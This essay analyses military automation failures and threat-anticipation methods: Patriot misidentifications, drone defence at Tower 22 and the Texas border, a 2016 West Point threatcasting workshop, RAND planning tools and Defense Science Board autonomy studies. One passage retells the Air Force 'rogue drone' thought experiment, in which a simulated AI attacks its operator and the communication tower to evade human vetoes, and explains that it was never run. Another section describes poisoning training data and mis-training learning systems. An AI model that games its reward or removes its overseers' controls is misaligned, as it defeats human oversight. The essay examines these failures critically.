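Suppose failing to shelter is 500 times as bad as waking the base unnecessarily. The alarm is then worthwhile if the probability of an attack is at least 0.2 per cent. Tower 22 had been warned about 90 minutes earlier that militias were discussing on social media a possible attack, so the probability that an unexplained object heading for the base was hostile was probably well above that. But at 140 false alarms a month, the base would wake nearly five times a day, and people would start to stay in bed.

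The investigators also found reasons why the crew hesitated. An enlisted leader was in charge at night instead of an officer, and the team "did not feel fully empowered to make important decisions". They were exhausted from 12-hour shifts, and they could not tell from their radars whether an object was a drone. The Army has since cut the night shift to eight hours and added leaders and training. These changes are sensible, but no one can work out from the published findings how much each would have helped.

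### Lasers over the Texas border

Two incidents in February 2026 involved mistakes in the other direction. The Pentagon had let US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) use a high-energy laser near Fort Bliss, an Army base beside El Paso's airport. CBP fired it at what it thought was a Mexican cartel's drone. An official told NPR (2026) that the target now appeared to have been a mylar party balloon, and a source told ABC News (2026) that it was a balloon, but the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026) reports that the laser hit nothing. A balloon is plausible because a metallic coating can reflect radar, but these reports rest on anonymous officials who may have had the same information.

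The disruption to civil aviation is better established. Late on 10 February, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) closed the airspace over El Paso, initially for ten days. It lifted the closure after about eight hours, according to Muntean, Skores and Dautrich (2026), in *Pentagon shoots down US Customs and Border Protection drone with laser system*. White House officials attributed the closure to drones crossing the border. Officials cited by the German broadcaster DW said that the FAA feared the laser might endanger aircraft, and that the Army had gone ahead before a meeting on the subject planned for 20 February. That explanation fits the timing better, because the closure came days after the shot.

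On 25 February the military used a laser near Fort Hancock, about 50 miles away, to shoot down a "seemingly threatening" drone that turned out to belong to CBP. CBS News' *Pentagon shoots down Customs and Border Protection drone in Texas* reports that federal officials confirmed the shooting. The FAA extended its flight restrictions there, but commercial flights continued as normal. The lasers therefore disrupted civil aviation in El Paso, as reported, but hardly did so around Fort Hancock.

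CBP had not told the Pentagon that its drone would be in the area, according to CBS News' *Military laser misfire downs CBP drone in West Texas*. A sharper camera might not have prevented the mistake, because CBP and a cartel can fly similar aircraft. A shared list of flights would have let the military tell them apart at almost no cost. Unlike a higher threshold for firing, such a list can prevent false alarms without letting more enemies through.

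Senator Tammy Duckworth asked the inspectors general of three departments to investigate both incidents (Reuters, 2026). In March the Pentagon and the FAA began joint tests of the laser in New Mexico (Fortune, 2026). The military kept using the laser, and on the night of 25 August it disabled three drones in the Rio Grande Valley (Corpi, 2026).

CBS News' *Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75% after U.S. uses laser weapon* (2026) reported that by early September officials were claiming to have shot down 11 drones in less than two weeks and to have seen a 75 per cent fall in drones probing the border. The fall may be real, but two weeks is a short period, and smugglers may have moved elsewhere or learned to avoid detection. The number of drones shot down also does not measure accuracy, because the CBP drone would have counted as a success until someone recognised it.

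### What a human decision adds

People were already making decisions in these cases, though a common proposal is that a person should approve every shot. A crew launched the missile at the Tornado, an officer ordered the launchers to ready before the F/A-18 was hit, and the watch team at Tower 22 overlooked the drone without any software marking it as safe.

A person can still improve on the software. Suppose an operator reviews every alarm at the middle threshold in the table and rejects 90 per cent of the false ones, but also 10 per cent of the real ones. The share of friendly drones attacked falls from 7 to 0.7 per cent, and the share of enemy drones missed rises from 7 to 16 per cent. Reaching 0.7 per cent by raising the threshold instead would mean missing 29 per cent of enemy drones. To do better than a higher threshold, the operator needs information that the score leaves out, such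 as which friendly flights are due. An operator who sees only the software's classification cannot reliably tell real alarms from false ones.

After the shootings, a general asked the Army's researchers how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley argues that people are very poor at monitoring a machine that is nearly always right, and that a system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, even if the rules require human control. He had warned the Army about this in 1992, so he has some interest in being proved right. But the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board also found that Patriot crews had been taught to trust the system.

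Experiments can separate trust in automation from the other pressures of combat, though the participants are not always soldiers. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries did an identification task in a national-security setting. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants were members of the public with no lives at stake, so the results cannot show how often a missile crew would make the same mistake. The study also compared people who already differed in knowledge, so it does not establish whether teaching someone about AI would change their behaviour. The results are still evidence against assuming that people generally trust AI too much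 or too little.

Patriot's operational tests come closer to the real task because they use military crews. After 2003, the Army changed its training to include situations like the two shootings and taught operators to question the computer's classifications. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in tests of new software, particularly when events did not follow the script. He gives no rates, so we cannot tell whether the incidents had become less common, but his evidence suggests that crews had learned to recognise the mistakes of 2003 better than unfamiliar ones. He blames the incidents on courses that were still too short and postings that moved operators on before they became proficient.

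Hurst, in a collection published by the Modern War Institute at West Point, would let identification software run unsupervised only if the likely harm is small compared with the benefit, the harm is reversible, or an operator can limit the risk. By that standard, software could reasonably sound the alarm on its own at a base like Tower 22, because a false alarm is easily reversed. A missile launch needs an operator who can limit the risk. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was poorly placed to do so, because it had a minute to decide and little contact with other units.

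A large attack makes this harder still. The Defense Science Board recommended giving Patriot's operators more control, but it also expected future crews to face missiles and aircraft at the same time, which would leave them less time to exercise that control. Hawley accepts that many missiles arriving together could overwhelm operators who insisted on checking each one. Crews would then need to trust the automation more than they normally should, and to recognise quickly whether they were facing such an attack.

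## A 2016 West Point workshop that imagined the threats of 2026

The Army retrained its Patriot crews after the shootdowns of 2003, but the training could cover only mistakes already made. In August 2016 the Army Cyber Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, tried to identify threats before they caused harm. It asked 25 people at a two-day workshop to imagine attacks in 2026. They used threatcasting, a method in which groups imagine threats about ten years ahead, then work back to decide what to do now and which events would be warning signs.

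*A Widening Attack Plain*, Johnson's report on the workshop, reproduces the teams' worksheets, including their jokes and spelling mistakes. Johnson, a futurist at Arizona State University, also took part in the workshop. The worksheets show where many of the ideas came from, and now that the ten years have passed, readers can compare those ideas with what happened.

### Seven lists and a set of dice

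The organisers began with seven inputs. A psychologist spoke about how people detect threats, and a supply-chain specialist spoke about the small suppliers through which hackers reach large companies. Other talks covered intelligent tools, trends in warfare, the internet's lack of built-in security and terrorists' use of technology. The seventh was a set of scenarios for 2020 from the University of California, Berkeley. Groups condensed each input into a list of three to nine points. Teams then rolled dice to draw one point from each list and had to build a future from those points. They did this on both days and produced fourteen futures in total.

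Every future had to describe "a person in a place doing a thing". This forces a team to work out what the victim would notice first and what would become clear only later, details that a heading such as "supply-chain attack" doesn't specify. The dice make it harder for a team to write about the threat it already worries about most. The printed lists give 113,400 possible combinations, of which the workshop tried about one in 8,000.

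However, rolling dice could only combine items already on the lists, and nobody had put drones on any of them. The group was also less varied than it looks, because 13 of the 25 participants worked for the Army Cyber Institute. The others included a New York police representative, people from a bank and an insurer, and Chris Claremont, who wrote X-Men comics.

### Refrigerators that keep a scanner broken

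One team drew seven points, including one about devices that generate data and act on it without people, and one about how a small disruption to information can delay a supply chain. Those two shaped the story more than the other five, which included micro-targeting and international norms. In Johnson's published version, terrorists mount a six-step attack to smuggle a radioactive bomb through a container port in Brooklyn, where scanners check every container.

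1. The terrorists study the scanners for years and notice that they often fail when the temperature hovers around freezing. Posing as reporters, they offer to pay a port worker for news of the next failure.
2. They break into the supply-chain network through a small business in New Jersey. They can watch shipments but cannot alter them.
3. Two of the port's three scanners fail. The terrorists find the replacement detectors in a Pennsylvania warehouse, due to leave within hours.
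4. They rent control of millions of hacked smart refrigerators, which all order dairy products for express delivery at premium rates.
5. The shipping software is designed to maximise profit, so it sends the trucks to fetch milk and leaves the detectors where they are.
6. The port switches to inspecting a small share of the containers by hand, and the bomb gets through.

The main character is Mike, who supervises a distribution centre near the port. He notices the odd demand for milk and reads about the broken scanners, but he understands the connection only after the bomb has fatally injured him.

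According to the team's worksheet, the terrorists need such an elaborate plan because they cannot hack the scanner, which has no connection to outside networks. But its spare parts travel through the same warehouses as groceries. An engineer assessing the security of refrigerators would have no reason to consider port scanners, and the port's operators have no control over refrigerators.

The terrorists also wait for a breakdown instead of causing one, which matters for anyone estimating the risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that two scanners are out of action on one day in a hundred. Terrorists who fix a date in advance have a 1 per cent chance of finding them broken. If they can wait up to a year, and each day is independent, the chance is

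1 − 0.99³⁶⁵ ≈ 97%

A port that multiplied the probability of a breakdown by the probability of an attack would greatly underestimate the danger, because the attack depends on the breakdown.

### Working back from the explosion

The team then asked what could have prevented this future. In threatcasting, "gates" are actions the Army can take, and "flags" are events it cannot control. According to Johnson, a flag usually marks a point of no return. If an expected flag fails to appear, the team should reconsider whether the future it imagined is still likely. Milestones are targets for four and eight years ahead.

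| | What the refrigerator team listed |
|---|---|
| Gates | Keep enough people to override the automation and run it by hand; separate shipping lanes for different kinds of goods; share information about free transport capacity; find other ways to scan containers |
| Flags | Trucks and ordering systems become too closely linked to run by hand; homes order their own supplies; no return to manual methods is possible |
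| By 2020 | Procedures for human oversight; secure position and supply-chain data; secure protocols for household devices |
| By 2024 | Separate shipping lanes in use; orders held back when the network is full; industrial 3D printing of spare parts |

The Army controls few of these gates, since the shipping company decides how to ration its trucks. Johnson divides the workshop's gates into actions the Army can take itself, those that need partners, and those it can only influence others to take, and he expects the last two groups to be harder. He also acknowledges that the Army cannot defend large parts of the area these attacks would cover.

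The flags have a different weakness, because the team set no threshold for "smart homes". The flag might count as raised when 1 per cent of homes order milk automatically or when half of them do. Another team, which imagined a government scoring its citizens, came closer to a usable warning sign by specifying "75% penetration" for connected devices.

### Corrupted data and predictable systems

At the end of the workshop the participants sorted their futures by theme, and two of the themes were threats. One, which Johnson calls the "War on Reality", concerns corrupted data. An opponent who can alter the data an autonomous system relies on can control what the system does without breaking into it. His example is from 2013, when hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The S&P 500 fell by about 1 per cent,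 losing $136 billion in value, before it recovered. Spoofed satellite signals and misleading road signs work the same way on vehicles.

Johnson adds that attackers could use AI to watch for openings made by others, much as the terrorists waited for a broken scanner. If a protester took down a system for an afternoon, a criminal group that had never met the protester could exploit the gap.

The other threat is titled "Efficiency is Easy to Hack". Companies automate to cut costs or raise output, and an opponent who knows what a system is designed to maximise can predict how it will respond to false information. For example, a warehouse that can send out 100 truckloads a day might normally send 30 urgent loads and 50 ordinary ones, always sending the urgent ones first. If hacked refrigerators add 80 urgent orders a day, the warehouse has 110 urgent loads to send, and no ordinary freight leaves,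 including the detectors. The software has made no error and reports record revenue for the day.

With the team's separate shipping lanes, the company could reserve ten truckloads a day for repair parts. This would get the detectors out, but the company would give up ten profitable loads a day whenever the warehouse was full. Attackers who knew about the reserve could still fill it with false orders for repair parts, so the company would also have to verify who was ordering.

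Both themes are sound descriptions of how such systems can fail, though the workshop is weaker evidence that these threats matter more than others. Johnson writes that threatcasting "revealed" the weakness of efficient systems, which appeared in several futures. But the organisers had chosen supply chains and automation as inputs, and each team had to include a point from both lists. The refrigerator team's worksheet also includes an instruction to show how a cyber threat "make[s] it into the physical world", so the futures were likely to feature supply chains, automation and physical harm. Agreement between the teams counts for less because they had started from the same information, as with the Patriot units that confirmed each other's false missile.

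### Driverless cars, care robots and ways to switch them off

Several other futures concern machines that operate near people. In "Infernal Combustion", foreign agents tamper with the laptop of a self-driving car company's technical chief while he is at dinner during a motor show in Geneva. They use the laptop to insert malicious code into the cars' fail-safe systems. During rush hour, cars across the United States speed up and change lanes at random on highways and in tunnels, and crashes outside military bases slow the Army's response.

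The team suggested careful code reviews, disposable devices for foreign travel, a way for the driver to take control, and a government-controlled "all stop" that would disable every autonomous vehicle. The driver's override is of little use in a robotaxi. The all-stop is risky because it is a remote override, like the one the imagined attackers add to the fail-safe system. Anyone who gained control of it could halt traffic across the country. San Francisco's power cut in December 2025 showed how much disruption stationary robotaxis can cause in a single city.

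Switching off the machines also fails in "The Robot Pain Train". Robots that relieve patients' pain start to increase it because someone tampered with their chips during manufacture. Regulators recommend shutting them down, but the hospitals have replaced the staff and run down the drugs they used before. At first everyone blames the robots, and nobody suspects an outsider has taken them over. In "DetroitX", a teenager turns the traffic lights green so he can race his friends safely. The delays force freight trains to make up time, and they crash. He is the only character in the fourteen futures who causes a disaster without meaning any harm.

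The workshop's advice on human control of such machines is mostly sensible but unfinished. Participants wanted machines that could explain their decisions, tests to find the right level of human control, and a minimum ratio of human backup to automation in critical systems, but they did not say how to calculate that ratio. One group proposed building a "backdoor" into every automated system so that people could regain access, but this has the same flaw as the all-stop.

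The notes of a discussion record a better idea. Somebody argued that a fail-safe must have a physical component and be independent of the system it protects. The US Navy reached a similar conclusion about nine years later, when it fitted its uncrewed boats with a physical button after the 2025 towing accident.

### The record to late 2026

The ratings below count only events that became public between the end of the workshop and November 2026. "Occurred" means both the mechanism and the main result came about. "Partly occurred" means only one of them did, or the cause was different. "Not occurred" means no case has been publicly confirmed. "Missed" describes a development that caused serious harm or disruption but appears in none of the fourteen futures.

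| Claim or development | Record | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers use masses of household devices against other targets | In October 2016 a network of hacked cameras and recorders disrupted major websites | Occurred |
| China fields its own satellite navigation system | It completed worldwide coverage in 2020 | Occurred |
| False satellite positions lead a fishing boat into Chinese custody | In 2017 receivers on ships in the Black Sea placed them at an airport on land; no confirmed arrest | Partly occurred |
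| Self-driving cars fail in a city when networks go down | San Francisco, December 2025, because of a power cut instead of an attack | Partly occurred |
| Someone tampers with devices during manufacture and they injure their users | Pagers exploded in Lebanon in 2024, but not medical robots | Partly occurred |
| Driverless trucks are commonplace by 2025 | Commercial trips without a driver began in Texas in 2025, on a small scale | Partly occurred |
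| Hackers cause a fatal crash by taking over automated vehicles | No publicly confirmed case | Not occurred |
| Household devices place false orders to delay a vital shipment | No publicly confirmed case | Not occurred |
| Armies and militias use cheap small drones as weapons in large numbers | Ukraine; the attack on Tower 22 | Missed |
| Bystanders immobilise driverless cars by simple physical means | Traffic cones in San Francisco, 2023 | Missed |
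| A whole fleet repeats its own software's mistake, with no attacker | Waymo's cars and school buses, 2025–26 | Missed |

Both developments that fully occurred were under way when the teams met. China's system already covered its own region, and criminals were already assembling networks of household devices. The workshop did worst on failures without an enemy and on attacks that require no computer, because the institute had asked about cyber threats. But a planner who used the fourteen futures to predict how driverless cars would fail in public would have prepared for foreign hackers and not for protesters who used cones to stop the cars.

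The drones are the most striking omission because one participant had written about them six months earlier. In *Battlefield Asymmetric Robotic Threat*, Korpela, Bennett and Maxwell (2016) warned that poorly funded opponents could buy robots for well under $25,000 each, add free software and send them in swarms, and that the US military neither anticipated such attacks nor was ready for them. Maxwell then helped to write two of the West Point futures, one about a criminal hacker and the other about the misled fishing boat. The workshop's list of flags mentions drones that kill autonomously, but its method did not lead any team to work out what cheap ones would do to an army.

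In Ukraine, small drones have made open fields among the most dangerous places to be, which Korpela and colleagues did not foresee. They expected small robots to be most lethal in towns, where an operator can hide and communications are better, and much harder to direct in open country. Their article was still a better guide to the threat from small drones than the workshop, with its 25 participants and fourteen stories.

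Hindsight can distort ratings like these, as the case of the pagers shows. Israel hid explosives in thousands of them before they reached members of Hezbollah. The workshop predicted this if its claim was that someone would tamper with a product before delivery and injure its users, but not if its claim was that someone would subvert the chips in medical robots. Nobody in 2016 wrote down which claim would count, so judges can choose the one that suits their view of the workshop.

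Vague flags have the same problem. The workshop's report lists two dozen flags, including a global recession and the hacking of "a benign product". If each had a 30 per cent chance of matching some event over ten years, about seven would appear to come true by luck alone. One flag concerns an election hack that makes people doubt the result, and beside it Johnson cites a news story from 30 December 2016, four months after the workshop. Readers can tell that this flag was a real forecast only from the worksheets, which show that a team wrote it down in August.

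The story about failing networks also has inconsistent dates. It is set during the Los Angeles Olympics, which are due in 2028, but the team's worksheet gives 2026 as the estimated date. A forecast can also look wrong because the warning led people to prevent the threat. There is no evidence that this happened with any of the fourteen futures, but because it is possible, a low score does not prove that a workshop was useless. The table includes only a selection of rows, so their totals are not a success rate.

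A fairer test would have teams write precise claims with probabilities and deadlines, and have judges rate them without knowing which team or method produced them. The Army Cyber Institute had an opportunity to run such a test. Its *Threatcasting Report and Lab Series Envision Threats and Solutions* (2017) announced two workshops a year for the next five years, each producing its own actions and indicators.

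### What a vivid story adds, and what it hides

Scenarios can reveal combinations that ordinary assessments overlook, because most consider one machine or one organisation at a time. In the terms of ISO 21448, the standard on vehicles that are dangerous without being faulty, a good scenario can move a hazard from unknown to known without anyone getting hurt. Two days of 25 people's time also costs far less than a single air-defence missile.

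A scenario does not have to be probable to be useful in this way. The refrigerator story raises questions that a port could answer within a week, such as whether outsiders can see when it has ordered a spare part, whether that part travels with ordinary freight, and how many containers inspectors open when the scanners are down. If the answers are bad, the port has found a weakness.

Treating the story as a forecast is a mistake, because each detail makes it easier to picture but less likely to come true exactly as told. If the attack depends on six independent steps, each with an even chance of working, the whole plan succeeds less than 2 per cent of the time. Yet people tend to judge a more detailed story as more likely. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported in 1983 that one group of professional forecasters gave a low probability to a break in relations between the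 United States and the Soviet Union. Another group gave a higher probability to a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break, which cannot be more likely than the break alone.

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps works less well when there is an opponent, who can wait, try again or replace a step that fails. Somebody is much more likely to exploit a priority system in some way than to carry out this particular plot. Johnson is therefore right to look for patterns across the futures and to insist that no single one is correct.

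Readers can also miss a gap in a fluent story. In the published version, the port worker reports the broken scanners late on the day before the attack, yet the bomb arrives from abroad in a container the next day. A ship usually needs a week or more to cross an ocean, so the terrorists would have to keep a bomb close to the port until the scanners failed, which would greatly increase their chances of being caught. The story gives no hint of how they manage this.

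Fear makes such gaps harder to notice. Lempert, Trujillo and colleagues observe in *Comparing Alternative U.S. Counterterrorism Strategies* that both experts and the public have trouble comparing responses to terrorism, because the subject is emotional and deeply uncertain. A story that ends with a dirty bomb in New York is likely to get more attention than one about a stalled truck, regardless of which is more probable.

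### A thought experiment that became a test

People can also repeat an invented story without saying that it is invented. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. Willison (2023), a software developer, quotes the key passage from the society's blog post about the talk. According to the post, a drone in "one simulated test" had to destroy missile sites, and a human operator made the final decision on each attack. The drone had been trained to prefer destroying the sites, so it treated the operator's refusals as obstacles and attacked the operator. Gizmodo quotes Hamilton as saying that once the drone lost points for killing the operator, it destroyed the communication tower that the operator was using to hold it back.

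The story of a drone that had turned on its operator spread quickly. *Air Force official’s musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (Demarest, 2023) reports that on 2 June an Air Force spokesperson said the service had run no such simulation and that Hamilton had described a "hypothetical thought experiment". Hamilton told the society that he had misspoken and that the idea came from outside the military. PC Gamer's *Rogue simulated AI drone never turned on its masters after all* quotes him as saying, "We've never run that experiment". The magazine had corrected its headline, but the article's web address still reflects the original story.

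The thought experiment does make the valid point that designers who penalise one bad action at a time may simply redirect the machine to another. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the drone earns 10 points for each missile site it destroys and finds ten sites, but the operator forbids three of the attacks. Obeying earns 70 points, while getting rid of the operator earns 100. A 50-point penalty for killing the operator reduces that 100 to 50, which is less than the drone earns by obeying. But destroying the tower still earns 100 if nobody has attached a penalty to it.

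This is a fact about the scoring rule, and it does not show whether a training program would discover the trick, or how often. The drone could discover it only if the simulation included a tower and let the drone attack it. A real test would have answered these questions, and other researchers could have repeated it. Hamilton argued correctly that nobody needed to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible. But people had believed the story because they thought the outcome had been observed, and an observed failure deserves a much stronger response than a plausible one.

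The West Point report runs a similar risk. Johnson describes its futures as "based on facts and modeled by professionals". In the published refrigerator story, manual inspections gave the terrorists a 90 per cent chance of getting the bomb through. The figure is not in the team's worksheet, and nobody explains where it came from. On a briefing slide, without the rest of the story, it would look like the result of a study.

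### Planning without choosing a future

RAND, a research organisation that works extensively for the US armed forces, had developed ways of planning for an unpredictable future well before the workshop. One of them, assumption-based planning, starts from an existing plan instead of a story. Dewar (1993) developed it for the Army in *Assumption-based planning*. RAND's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002) traces many unwelcome surprises to an assumption that leaders had not expected to fail or had forgotten they were making.

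Dewar sets out five steps. Planners first list the assumptions behind the plan, then pick out those that are "load-bearing", meaning the plan fails without them, and vulnerable to a plausible event. For each of these, they look for signposts, shaping actions and hedging actions. Signposts are signs that the assumption is weakening, much like threatcasting's flags. Shaping actions help to keep the assumption true, as many of threatcasting's gates do. Hedging actions prepare for its failure.

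For example, the Navy's plan for towing uncrewed boats out of a Californian harbour in 2025 assumed that the autonomy software would stay off until the boats were well out to sea. That assumption was load-bearing, and one mistaken message made it fail. A signpost might have been a log entry showing that the software was attempting to change mode. The physical button that the Navy added afterwards is a shaping action. A hedge would have been a way for the towing captain to stop the boat or release the line. Planners could identify these measures without imagining the accident in detail, just by asking what would happen if the software came on early.

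The assumption is easy to spot now, but a planner in 2025 might have listed fifty others and left it out. Assumption-based planning also helps little with threats to things nobody has a plan for, and the West Point participants were partly looking for such threats.

Robust decision making, another RAND method, compares plans across many possible futures to find actions that do reasonably well relative to the alternatives whatever happens. Lempert and Popper developed it from the early 1990s, while working on climate change and on the former communist countries' move to market economies. In *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013) contrast the method with the usual approach of planning for the best estimate of the future.

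To illustrate the difference, suppose a base can spend its money on jammers, guns or some of each. The invented figures give the percentage of attacking drones that each choice would stop.

| Choice | Drones that rely on radio | Drones that fly themselves | Largest shortfall from the best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jammers | 90 | 20 | 50 |
| Guns | 60 | 70 | 30 |
| Some of each | 80 | 60 | 10 |

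A planner who is convinced that the enemy will use radio-controlled drones should buy jammers. But the mixture is never more than 10 percentage points worse than the best choice, whereas the jammers could be 50 points worse. If p is the share of attacking drones that will rely on radio, the jammers stop more than the mixture only when

90p + 20(1 − p) > 80p + 60(1 − p)

which means that p must exceed 80 per cent. The planner no longer has to predict p, only to judge whether it is safe to assume that it will be that high. Real analyses do this by computer for a wide range of futures and then identify the conditions under which each plan fails.

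*Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, Warren and colleagues, 2016) applied the method to the mix of bombs and missiles that aircraft should carry. It warned that the Pentagon's existing planning might be vulnerable to "predictive failure". RAND presents the study as a proof of concept, so the study suggests that the method could improve defence plans but does not show that it has.

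The method needs a model that can calculate how each plan performs, and somebody has to decide which futures go into it. The table above has two kinds of drone. A planner in 2016 might have correctly predicted that people would continue to steer most small drones, concluded that the drones would therefore rely on radio, and bought jammers. Russia and Ukraine have since flown large numbers of drones that a person steers through a long optical fibre, which a jammer cannot interrupt. Someone would have had to think of these drones and add them to the table, because the model only tests the futures it is given. A workshop with dice is one way to try to think of such futures.

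## The Defense Science Board's studies and the red teams that followed

Besides using workshops and planning models, the Pentagon asks its scientific advisers what might go wrong. The Defense Science Board, which examined Patriot's failures in 2005, published studies of autonomy in 2012, 2016 and 2020. All three recommended red teams, groups assigned to attack their own side's systems to find weaknesses. The Board had already devoted a whole report to military red teams in 2003, according to *DSB Reports*, its public list of publications.

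### 2012: a study of how to use more drones

The Pentagon's acquisition chief commissioned the first of the three studies in March 2010 and gave the Board nine tasks. Most concerned how to use autonomy sooner and more widely. One was to anticipate new vulnerabilities that might come from relying on autonomous systems in battle, especially any that an adversary could exploit.

The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) reports that American forces went from 54 deployed uncrewed aircraft in 2001 to nearly 8,000 in 2011. None of these aircraft carried countermeasures against attack. They had flown almost entirely against opponents with no air force and little ability to jam them, so their good record in Iraq and Afghanistan was weak evidence of how they would do against a stronger enemy.

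The Board's main worry was the radio link. An aircraft that depends on a distant operator for every change of plan is vulnerable when the link slows down or drops out. An enemy could jam the link or hack into it. The Board noted that an enemy could also, without any technical skill, outbid the United States for the commercial satellite capacity that American drones partly relied on. It also warned that commercial processors exposed drones to tampering anywhere in the global supply chain.

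A separate list of "self-imposed vulnerabilities" is odder, because it gives reasons the armed forces might have too few drones rather than ways a drone can fail. It includes restrictive rules of engagement, a shortage of senior officers who championed drones, and the habit of cutting drone budgets after each war, which "could be the biggest vulnerability of them all". The emphasis is understandable, because the Pentagon had asked for a plan to realise the potential of autonomy as fast as possible. Six manufacturers had also briefed the study, and several of its members worked for defence companies. These members knew the machines well, but their employers stood to gain from selling more of them.

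The Board was nevertheless right about small drones. It warned that an enemy could launch them covertly from the ground and that they would be hard to stop even where the United States controlled the air. It added that a crowd of cheap drones flying at random could disrupt American aircraft much as geese disrupt a runway. The 2016 West Point workshop missed this threat, although the Board had published its warning four years earlier.

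The Board recommended that intelligence agencies assess other countries' autonomous systems and that war games include them, without assuming that an enemy would follow American rules. It also wanted each service to set up red teams to study American systems and work out how an adversary would respond. It did not say how large these teams should be, what access they should have, or who would have to fix what they found. The Board called cyber security important but said it lacked the resources to examine the subject thoroughly.

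### 2016: machines that an enemy can train

The next study began in November 2014, again with a request to find out what was holding back the use of autonomy. The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) concluded that the central problem was trust. Commanders need reason to believe that a machine will work and, once it is in use, a way to tell whether it is operating outside the conditions it can handle.

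The Board listed several reasons why this is difficult. A machine may use different sensors from the people beside it and so work from a different picture of the same scene. It may be unable to detect that its satellite signal is false. It may pursue a different goal from its operators. The Board's example was a series of airline accidents in the 1990s in which the crew was trying to land while the flight computer was commanding a climb for another attempt.

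An adversary can also stage misleading events to "mis-train" software that learns from experience. This doesn't require tampering with the software or falsifying its records. In an invented example, a supply vehicle chooses whichever of two roads has the lower incident rate. The northern road has had 2 incidents in 100 trips, and the southern road 5 in 100. An enemy then stages 10 harmless disturbances during the next 20 trips on the northern road. That road's incident rate rises to 12 in 120, or 10 per cent, so the vehicle switches to the southern road, where the enemy is waiting.

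The Board also noticed that some requirements create weaknesses. Designers often make a drone return to base when it detects a fault, and an enemy could trigger that fallback, much as protesters in San Francisco later used traffic cones to stop robotaxis.

The Board proposed that red teams attack a system at every stage of its life. They would start with simulations of the concept, when a bad idea is still easy to abandon, then move to more realistic simulations and finally to exercises with human operators. A good red team needs to understand the system's mission in detail, which usually means working closely with the people who build or use it, but it also has to remain independent of them. The Board acknowledged this tension and suggested a community in which red teams could develop their methods together without revealing secrets about particular systems.

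The formal recommendation, however, reduces all this to one line calling for "red teaming at all stages of autonomous system development". It does not specify how much red teaming is enough or whether a red team could delay a system it had broken, so a programme manager could comply by hiring two people for a week.

### 2020: making the enemy's machines fail

By 2020 the Pentagon was asking instead how well the United States could defeat other countries' autonomous systems, then and 30 years ahead, on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in computer networks. The Defense Science Board's *Counter Autonomy* (2020) gave the subject its name. The term covers any means of making an autonomous system fail in its mission, including making its operator distrust it. The table gives an invented example of each method the Board mentioned, used against a patrol drone.

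| Method | Example | What the operator may notice |
|---|---|---|
| Destroying the machine | Shooting it down | The drone goes silent |
| Confusing its sensors | Sending a false satellite signal | A position that looks normal |
| Poisoning its data | Slipping mislabelled pictures into its training set | Nothing, until the drone meets a similar scene |
| Attacking through a network | Sending a false command to land | An unexpected landing |
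| Undermining trust | Staging a few embarrassing false alarms | A drone that seems unreliable |

Trust is an attractive target because a small attack can have a large effect. If an enemy makes three drones out of 100 land in the wrong town, a cautious commander may ground the other 97 until somebody finds out why. The restrictions on Patriot after the shootdowns of 2003 showed that a loss of trust can limit a weapon's use even without enemy action.

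Grounding the drones may be right, since the other 97 may have the same weakness. The Board warned in 2016 that too much trust leads to misuse, and so does too little. An enemy could also exploit excessive trust by leaving a weakness alone through months of routine patrols and using it only on the day of an attack. The best protection against both too much and too little trust is a quick way to find out what went wrong and which other machines it affects. A red team that attacks only the software would not test this, because the outcome depends on what the operators and their commanders do next.

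The definition also covers protecting American systems from the same methods, which the Board called "counter-counter autonomy". The Board found that the government concentrated on fielding its own autonomous systems and paid very little attention to defeating other people's. It "struggled to find programs" on the subject, with one major exception, the many projects for stopping drones.

This finding is plausible but hard to check, because the public summary does not list or count the programmes the Board examined. It also depends on what counts as counter autonomy. A jammer that blocks satellite navigation can defeat an autonomous boat, but the office that buys it may classify it as electronic warfare. Under the Board's broad definition, even an ordinary missile counts if its target is an autonomous aircraft. The finding is better evidence that nobody was responsible for the subject as a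 whole than that the United States had few ways to defeat such machines.

To address that gap, the Board recommended a single senior official for counter autonomy, separate from the leaders responsible for autonomy but with equal authority, "to ensure independent thinking". It also wanted each service to create an opposing force, a unit that plays the enemy in exercises, to imitate hostile autonomous systems. The services would set up red teams able to attack machines on land, at sea and in the air together. Other recommendations covered research, hiring, and tests of whether American systems could withstand counter autonomy throughout their working lives.

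The Board also proposed a community for autonomous systems modelled on the one for stealth aircraft, in which the people who hide aircraft from radar work alongside those who try to detect them. Each side would quickly learn what the other could do. Designers and attackers of autonomous systems would have to consult each other far more often, because an update can change a drone's software overnight, while a stealth aircraft's shape changes slowly.

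The summary sets no deadlines or budgets for the official, the opposing force or the red teams.

### What became of the recommendations

It is unclear whether the Pentagon appointed the official whom the Board described. Its most visible step since then was the creation in August 2025 of Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which has the narrower job of coordinating defences against small drones. That was a sensible response to the war in Ukraine and the attack on Tower 22, but it strengthened the one part of counter autonomy that already had many programmes.

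The Army has made some progress on the opposing force. In 2022 Brigadier General Curtis Taylor, then commander of the Army's National Training Center in California, described an exercise in which the centre's opposing force attacked a defended position with a swarm of 40 small drones. Such training probably prepares soldiers better for a real swarm. However, the Army was already watching drones transform the war in Ukraine, so the exercise is weak evidence that anyone was following the Board's advice. Many drones can also fly at once without making decisions, and an opposing force that only flies them in numbers would not teach soldiers how to deceive autonomous software.

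All three reports called for red teams, and all four co-chairs of the 2012 and 2016 studies were among the 12 members of the 2020 task force. The repeated call might mean that the services had ignored the earlier reports, but it could also reflect the shared members. Their agreement over eight years shows that they still thought red teams necessary, but it counts for less than the same conclusion from three separate groups would.

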